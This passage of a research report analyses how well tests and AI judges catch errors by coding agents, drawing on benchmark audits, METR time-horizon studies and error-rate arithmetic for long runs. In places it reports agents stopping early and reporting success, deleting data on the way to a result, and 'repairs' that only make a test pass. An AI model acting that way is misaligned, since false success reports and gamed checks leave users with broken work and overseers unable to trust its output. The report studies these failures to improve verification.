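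*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to add stronger tests to the same benchmark. The model first wrote tests for previously untested code near each fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The UTBoost tests had rejected 105 of the same patches (about 1%). With the new tests, the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

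Most of the improvement over asking a model for more tests came from the tests written against wrong fixes. The model's initial tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Extending them to code that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding the tests against wrong fixes raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that only the new tests caught. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

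In 53 tasks, the new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the developers' fix, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. Without those tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

The 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, not the share of errors that the tests missed. The study's thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. If all of those were wrong, adding the wrong patches that the tests accepted gives 6,143 wrong attempts, of which the original tests caught roughly 64%. This is probably too high, because even the strengthened tests will have missed some errors and the original tests may have rejected some correct work.

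### Correct work that tests reject

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The sample was far from random, since a good model would keep failing tasks with bad tests, but the flawed tasks it contains mean that at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

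In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one task loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct patch that used another name would fail before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

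These flaws also affect what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In at least one, its reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the project's release notes that the task didn't mention.

If half of the 3,959 rejected attempts were correct, the original tests caught 48% of the errors rather than 64%. Half is probably too high, because an agent's attempt can be wrong even when the task's test is flawed.

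OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. Human reviewers identified tests that checked too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. Trying to break the tests appears to expose more gaps than reading them does. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by 16 percentage points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

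False rejections have different effects when an agent can see the tests, as it usually can in a real run. An agent that sees a test loading `get_annotation` can rename its function, which takes one step. A test with a wrong expected value, like those from step 150 of the billing migration, is more dangerous. An agent that had rounded the tax correctly would fail the test and probably change its code to match, introducing the kind of error the test was meant to catch.

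### Work that passes but that nobody would merge

A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, and they look at more than whether the tests pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgments with test results. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier.

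The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgment is a noisy standard too. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

This does not mean that half of them contained errors, because while some failed to fix the issue or broke other code, others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

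METR also looked for false rejections and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. Task selection can explain why this result differs so much from OpenAI's audit. OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR checked a small sample from three projects. The failures of the top 30 agents in SWE-ABS probably resemble OpenAI's sample more closely, because strong agents mostly fail on hard tasks.

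Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what they would look for in a review. Some items are blockers, which would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the items it satisfies.

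In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function to print warnings and make all existing warnings use it. It sent the first line of each long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was exactly the same, so a test that compared output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest to the screen.

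Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points. The share of patches that cleared every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. Cognition does not report how many of the failing patches would have passed ordinary tests, so the scores can't be used to measure how much those tests miss.

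Tests miss the most when the task is to reorganize code without changing what it does. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, every model would have passed 60% to 80% if only the tests counted. Also requiring solutions to meet the experts' essential criteria lowered these pass rates by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. In one task, an agent added the new method but left the two old ones it should have removed or replaced.

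These studies, together with the cases of agents that deleted data on the way to a good result, suggest a list of properties that ordinary tests tend to leave out:

- The change touches only what it needs to.
- Whatever should have stayed the same did.
- Old code is gone once new code has replaced it.
- Other people can read the code, and it follows the project's conventions.
- The code will survive likely future changes.
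- The agent's own tests fail when the code is wrong.
- The work respects constraints that the user never wrote down.
- The agent did no damage along the way.

Some of these can cause errors later in a long run, even if they may seem like matters of taste. If the agent leaves the shop's old tax function next to the new one, a later step may call the wrong one. Several are also easy to check automatically. Lu and colleagues compare the files a patch changes with a list of permitted ones, and run the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail.

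### Reading the figures together

| Verifier | Measured against | Result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite by Claude Opus 5, from a specification | Mutants that each break one requirement | 55.5% caught | Egashira and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol for one issue | Agents' patches that fail the official tests | 88.6% caught, with 50.2% of correct patches accepted | Lu and colleagues, 2026 |
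| Tests by GPT-5.4 for existing code | A do-nothing stub and an expert's list | 44% of tasks passed; share of errors caught not measured | Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026 |
| Developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified | Extra tests, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% of accepted patches wrong; share caught not measured | Yu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified | Stronger extra tests, on all 500 tasks | 19.8% of accepted patches wrong, which implies that at most about 64% of errors were caught | Yu and colleagues, March 2026 |
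| Developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' decisions | About half of accepted patches not fit to merge; share caught not measured | METR, March 2026 |

These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully averaged or used to rank the verifiers. The 55.5% is a share of planted faults, the 88.6% is a share of failed patches, and the 19.8% is a share of patches that had already passed. The error rate among passed patches depends on the agent as well as the tests. If an agent gets 95 of 100 patches right and the tests accept all 100, only 5% of the accepted patches are wrong, even though the tests detected none of the errors.

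## How often agents err as the work gets longer

An agent that gets 95% of its patches right has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong in a series of 20 that build on each other. That figure assumes the agent is as accurate on the twentieth patch as on the first, and researchers disagree about whether agents' accuracy holds steady.

### A constant chance of error per step

The simplest model assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability a, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that nothing corrects any error. The chance of n correct steps in a row is then aⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest run that meets the requirement:

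n = ln(s) / ln(a)

| Step accuracy | Chance of 200 correct steps | Longest run at 50% success | Longest run at 80% success | Longest run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 82% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks hide progress. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on such a benchmark, but it doubles the number of steps an agent can do in a row. To finish a million steps even half the time, an agent must make fewer than 0.7 errors per million steps. That is why researchers who completed a run of that length chose each step by a vote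 among several samples.

The required success rate matters just as much. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% shortens the run an agent can complete by a factor of about 69, and this holds for any agent.

All three assumptions are doubtful. Agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, late steps may be harder than early ones, and one error may lead to others. Testing these assumptions requires data on how success changes with task length, and the best-known collection is METR's.

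### What METR's time horizons measure

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at a time horizon, its measure of how long a task an agent can complete. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. Typically about four engineers attempt a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

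log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, P is the agent's chance of completing it, and α and β are numbers fitted for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

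METR also warns against applying the figures to ordinary jobs. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project would. The tasks are also self-contained with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. The billing migration would count as long because the tax report at step 85 depends on the tax function from step 60.

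A horizon could give too high or too low an estimate of how often an agent leaves errors behind in unattended runs. A run counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or gives up, even though it has left no hidden error, and as a success if the agent makes an error the scoring program can't detect. METR looks for successes obtained by cheating and has people review suspicious runs, but the program still misses other errors.

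Published time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

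*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how it treated the times people took on tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

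Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a person, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent's error rate on half-hour jobs is a poor guide to its error rate on five-hour jobs.

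### Whether the risk stays constant

A hazard rate is the rate at which a run that has been correct so far goes wrong. In the simplest model, this rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this model fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fitted number per agent instead of two. Under this model, the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

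This lets us convert a horizon into an error rate. Suppose the billing migration would take an engineer three weeks, or 120 working hours, and the agent's half-life is 40 hours. The migration then lasts three half-lives, so the agent's chance of finishing it correctly is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. If the work takes 200 steps, the error rate is about 1% per step, counting only errors the agent doesn't fix itself.

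The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

The researcher Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success at length t is

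S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the overall scale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton got values of k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and stopped assuming a constant hazard. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for the people in METR's data.

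A falling hazard helps only people who can tolerate a high risk of failure. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one whose hazard falls does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
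| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| METR's type of curve, with a typical slope | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes | 25% |

The three agree exactly at 10 hours and roughly at 80%, where there is plenty of data. At 99% they differ by a factor of 17. The gap could be even larger in Hamilton's fits, and Ord quotes a case where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. The data don't favor either curve, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Anyone who will accept only a 1% chance of a surviving error is relying on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

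### Why easy and hard tasks can look like falling risk

Hamilton's result has another explanation, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 30% chance. Average success is then 84.5% on one-hour tasks and 73.5% on two-hour tasks, so 15.5% of runs appear to fail in the first hour and 13% of the survivors in the second. Success on ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks is 46.6% and 45.8%, so the apparent risk in the eleventh hour is only 1.9%. The apparent risk falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, leaving mostly easy ones with their 1% risk.

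Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if METR's curve is no steeper than a certain slope, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. The curve meets this condition whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For the Weibull curve, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within a task is at least 0.6, and no amount of data of this sort could show whether it is 0.6, 1 or 2.

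The difference matters for a run in progress. If the hazard falls as the agent works, an agent that has done 100 correct steps of the migration is less likely to err in the next 100 than it was in the first. If the tasks differ only in difficulty, those 100 steps are evidence that this migration is an easy one, but continuing does not lower the risk. If the hazard rises, the agent is more likely to err in the second 100 steps than it was in the first.

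### What running a task twice adds

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If the tasks are all equally difficult, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second figure. Zhao notes Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

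Once we know the spread in difficulty, we can work out how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, two fresh starts are safer than one long run, so the chance of two successes will match the chance of completing a single task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task will be longer than two hours.

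Zhao applied this to METR's data under many variations of the analysis and never found clear evidence of a falling hazard. Some of the strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five leading models in METR's older data release showed these signs, as did three of five in the newer release. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release clearly showed a rising hazard.

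This calculation depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths. Its eight-hour tasks could be harder from the first minute than its one-hour tasks, for example because the agent has more files to read, and the results would look the same as if the hazard rose during the work. Zhao proved that if results recorded only at the end of a task are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of them can show that it is false.

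### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption directly with tasks in which the short version is exactly the start of the long one. The prompt gives a model a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model must multiply the current value by the next number in one list, add the next number in the other, and write down the result. A 24-step task uses the first 24 entries of the lists from a 48-step task, so the first 24 correct answers are the same.

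Zhao ran four experiments and fixed the analysis of each in advance. Each used 100 new tasks, with eight attempts at each length. The table shows the drop, from the shorter task to the longer one, in the share of attempts that got all the shared steps right.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 percentage points |
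| Replication, with two settings for randomness | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the settings that Qwen3's developers recommend, the extra errors came late in those 24 steps. In the replication, 1.8% of the attempts that were still correct after step 18 went wrong during steps 19 to 24 of a 24-step task, compared with 13.4% during the same steps of a 48-step task. The error rate per step was about 0.3% in the shorter task and 2.4% in the longer one, although the work was the same.

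Most of the fall on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists. When Zhao gave the model lists of 48 entries but asked for only the first 24 values, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with lists of 24 entries and the same instruction. The longer lists added just 144 tokens, the word fragments that models read, so an overloaded memory did not cause the drop. Asking for more steps with the lists unchanged had little effect on Qwen3-8B. On gpt-oss-20b it lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, though part of that may come from attempts that gave no readable answer.

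The error rate also grew within the longer runs. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate dropped back to about its level in the first half. Splitting a job this way could also help real agents, if a person or program can confirm that the value passed to the next part is correct.

The experiments used small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a billing migration, where an agent can open the one file it needs instead of finding the 37th entry in a list. But they do show that the shop can't assume the agent's error rate on a 20-step job will hold for the first 20 steps of a 200-step job.

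### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple model also assumes that errors are independent, which Sinha and colleagues tested. To measure only whether a language model could keep carrying out a plan, they gave it everything else it needed, including a dictionary that assigned each word a number. At every turn, the language model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Every turn required the same work, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even for models that were nearly perfect on a single turn.

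Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the errors in it. They wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, so seeing their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. Larger models could carry out more turns, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

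When Qwen3 models used a hidden chain of reasoning before answering each turn, their accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on how many earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning models could also do far more steps in one turn.

Zhao's experiments also included reasoning models, one of them from the same Qwen3 family, and these models still did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. Reasoning seems to protect a model from imitating its earlier mistakes, but not from the other problems that length causes. It also can't protect an agent from relying on a wrong result that the agent has no reason to doubt. At step 85 of the migration, for example, the agent could reason correctly about how to add up the stored invoices and still produce a wrong tax report.

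A single error that a verifier misses can add several errors to the final count. For example, one wrong tax function might cause five errors. A formula that treats those five as independent will get the average number of errors right but will overestimate how many runs contain at least one.

### Dependent steps in real software

Errors are easy to count in arithmetic chains, but software steps are larger and fail in more ways. *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark from November 2026, has 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 interdependent steps. The best agent solved 18.5% of the tasks.

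If every step had the same chance of success, an 18.5% solve rate would imply 71% accuracy per step for tasks of five steps, 84% for ten and 89% for fifteen. These figures are far below the 99% in the simple model's first row, mainly because each benchmark step is a substantial piece of work. Each of the migration's 200 steps is a single change, and twenty such changes might make up one benchmark step. At 99% accuracy per change, all twenty would succeed 82% of the time, so the two sets of figures may be close.

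Some of the failures don't fit the model because the agents stopped before the last step and reported success. If an agent does seven of ten steps perfectly and then reports that it has finished, its one error is stopping early, which better coding would not have prevented. A verifier that tests only the code present could miss this error, but checking the work against a list of required steps would catch it. Anyone who estimates p by counting faulty changes should count early stopping separately.

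### The error rate on a new task

The best evidence on how well benchmark figures carry over to everyday work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the research tasks that the company delegates to its coding agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

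*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this data, and similar data from Google, with forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon on internal work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates on METR's scale for the same models are more than six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived these estimates indirectly from a general index of AI capability. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks with clear right answers, because a program has to score them.

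The gap is too wide to dismiss, but different error rates explain only part of it. With a constant hazard, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, not 12. OpenAI's agents must be failing many short tasks, as one would expect if the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the delegated tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

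Before taking any measurements, the shop could use the 1% per step from the half-life calculation, but only as a starting guess. Error rates for Zhao's models ranged from 0.3% to 2.4% on identical steps, and the larger steps of *Multi-step SWE* imply rates above 10%. At 80% success with no verifier, an error rate of 0.3% allows a run of 74 steps, while 2.4% allows nine.

Measuring p precisely requires checking many steps. Suppose the staff have the agent do three earlier migrations of 200 steps each, review every step by hand, and find six errors. The estimate of p is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the longest run with an 80% chance of success could be anywhere from 10 to 60 steps. Showing that p is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 steps without an error, or 15 whole migrations. This assumes that steps fail independently. If some migrations are much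 harder than others, the staff will learn more by checking a few steps in each of many migrations than by checking many steps in one.

The test jobs should also be as long as the planned run. Following Zhao, the staff could record whether the work is still correct at, say, step 50, both in jobs that end there and in jobs that continue to step 200. If the agent does worse by step 50 of the long jobs, its error rate on short jobs is too low an estimate for the migration.

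## Calculating a run length from error rate and detection rate

An unchecked agent that errs on 1% of its steps can take only five steps before the chance of at least one error passes 5%. If a verifier catches some of the errors and the agent fixes them, the run can be longer, and we can calculate how much longer with simple arithmetic.

### The formula

At each step, the agent introduces an error with probability p. The verifier catches it with probability c, and the agent then removes it completely with probability r. The agent therefore gets rid of a share cr of its errors, and surviving errors arise at a rate per step of

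q = p(1 − cr)

Suppose that in the billing migration p is 1%, c is 55% (roughly what the best model's tests caught in TestSuiteBench) and every repair works. In 10,000 steps the agent makes 100 errors. The tests catch 55 and the other 45 remain, so q is 0.45%.

If the steps are independent and equally risky, a run of n steps leaves no surviving error with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The shop wants this to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk it accepts. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) ≥ ln(1 − ε). When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so the longest acceptable run is about

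n = −ln(1 − ε) / q

This is the elementary constant-hazard model, applied to surviving errors instead of all errors. For a 5% risk the numerator is 0.0513. For any small risk ε it is close to ε, so halving the accepted risk roughly halves the longest run. The table gives the longest run at 5% risk, to the nearest step.

| Error rate (p) | Repair rate (r) | No verifier | c = 55% | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
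|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 5 | 11 | 51 | 513 | No limit |
| 1% | 90% | 5 | 10 | 27 | 47 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 51 | 114 | 513 | 5,129 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 90% | 51 | 102 | 270 | 471 | 513 |

With perfect repair, the run length depends on the share of errors that the verifier misses, so improving detection helps most when c is already high. Raising c from 55% to 56% lengthens the run by about 2%, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles it.

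For the whole 200-step migration, c would have to reach about 97.4%. None of the test suites in the studies described so far came close. If p were 0.1%, c would have to reach only about 74%. A few suites reached that, but they also rejected a good deal of correct work.

If repair is perfect, cutting either the agent's error rate, p, or the share of errors the tests miss, 1 − c, by the same factor lengthens the run equally. Starting from p = 1% and c = 90%, the shop can double the run by lowering p to 0.5% or by raising c to 95%. Longer runs therefore don't always require more checking, because a more reliable agent can run longer with the same tests. Coverage is the main limit only when the shop has more room to improve it than to improve the agent.

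### Failed repairs put a ceiling on the run

Since c and r enter the formula only as a product, even perfect detection leaves the errors that repairs fail to fix, which limits the run to −ln(1 − ε) / (p(1 − r)) steps. With p = 1% and r = 90%, this limit is 51 steps, so no detection rate is high enough for the 200-step migration. Even with perfect detection, the shop would need to lower the error rate to about 0.26% or raise the repair rate to about 97.4%.

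Published measurements of r are rare. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports one for Leni, a commercial AI business analyst made by Dastidar's own company. After Leni edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the results with the user's request. On 397 spreadsheet tasks, 40 first drafts contained errors. The small model flagged eight of these drafts, and Leni repaired six of the eight, so c = 8/40 = 20% and r = 6/8 = 75%.

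With p = 1%, those figures would lengthen a run from five steps to six. Perfect detection with the same repair rate would allow 21. Dastidar concludes that better detection could add up to 8 percentage points to Leni's score and better repair at most half a point. The 8 points assume that Leni would repair every newly caught error. At the measured repair rate, the gain would be 6 points, so detection is still much weaker than repair in this system. But r is estimated from only eight attempted repairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%, so the run length under perfect detection could be anywhere from 9 to about 70 steps.

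An agent may fail to repair an error because it can't find the cause. Wang and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark of recorded agent runs, on which the best model located only 11% of the errors. Newer models may do better. A repair can also pass the test and still be wrong. If the agent had responded to the failed refund test in the migration by refusing all second refunds, the test would have passed, but a customer owed another $10 would not have received it. Wrong repairs that the verifier accepts are the most dangerous, because after a failed test the agent can try again or stop.

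Repairs can also damage work that was right to begin with. Dastidar adds two quantities to the model for this: the false-alarm rate f, which is the chance that the verifier rejects a correct step, and the breakage rate b, which is the chance that the agent then spoils it. The rate of surviving errors becomes

q = p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)fb

Suppose the tests catch 90% of errors and every repair of a real error works, but the tests also reject 5% of correct steps and the agent spoils one in ten of those. These false alarms shorten the safe run from 51 steps to 9 at p = 1%, and from 513 steps to 10 at p = 0.1%, where the agent would have managed 51 with no tests. A verifier helps only when the rate at which it gets errors fixed, pcr, is greater than the rate at which its false alarms lead to spoiled steps, (1 − p)fb. As agents make fewer errors, the harm from the same false alarm rate can therefore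 start to outweigh the benefit of checking. Dastidar saw no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, so Leni's rate is probably below 1%. By contrast, the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for single software issues rejected half of the correct patches. An agent that made errors in 1% of its patches and spoiled one in fifty of the correct ones that such tests rejected would do better without the tests.

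### Random misses and blind spots

A detection rate of 55% can describe a judging model that checks everything and has a 55% chance of catching each error, or a test suite that always catches violations of some requirements and never checks the others. Both verifiers allow 11 steps at p = 1%, but repeating the check improves detection only for the judging model.

If the three judgments are independent, they all miss an error with probability 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 9%. Together they catch 91% of errors, which allows a run of 56 steps. Running the test suite three times catches the same 55% each time, because repeating it can't reveal a violation of a rule that no test covers.

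Most verifiers probably miss some errors every time and others only sometimes. Suppose 30% of the agent's errors break requirements that a judge cannot assess, and the judge catches 79% of the rest, which again makes 55% overall. Three judgments would catch 69% of all errors and a hundred would catch 70%, so adding judgments could never extend the safe run beyond 17 steps.

Using different verifiers helps only if they miss different errors. In TestSuiteBench, the combined suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59% of the planted faults, but would have caught about 82% if the three models had missed faults independently. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a similar overlap among eight AI judges assessing answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of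 the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges' mistakes had been independent.

When most judges share a mistake, taking a vote among them can increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar compared asking one randomly chosen judge with asking nine times and following the majority. On the mathematics problems, the vote accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and also accepted more right ones. Voting therefore lowered the detection rate in mathematics and raised it on GPQA. These results support the recommendation by Wang and colleagues that rules for approving an agent's work count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

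A stricter rule is to accept a step only if every check accepts it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of this rule in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, assuming the agent redoes any rejected step. If the checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by the share of wrong work it accepts divided by the share of right work it accepts. For a check that accepts 45% of wrong work and 90% of right work, this factor is one half, so three such checks cut the odds to an eighth of what they would be without checks. But a correct step passes all three checks only 73% of the time, so at p = 1% the agent needs an average of 1.38 attempts per step, compared with 1.12 for a single check.

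### Retrying until the check passes

Many agents don't repair a rejected step. They discard it and try again until something passes. If the verifier never rejects correct work, each attempt has three possible outcomes. The attempt is right with probability 1 − p, wrong but accepted with probability p(1 − c), or wrong and rejected with probability pc, in which case the agent starts over. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

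p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The table shows this share for a verifier that catches 55% of errors. The last column gives the repair rate that would have the same effect in the original formula, which is (1 − p) / (1 − pc).

| Chance that an attempt is wrong | Average attempts until one passes | Accepted work that is wrong | Equivalent repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 4.8% | 95% |
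| 50% | 1.38 | 31% | 69% |
| 90% | 1.98 | 80% | 20% |

Retrying is almost as good as perfect repair on easy steps. But on a step that the agent nearly always gets wrong, the tests accept an answer after about two attempts on average, and four times out of five that answer is an error that nobody knows about. Without retries, the agent would have been visibly stuck.

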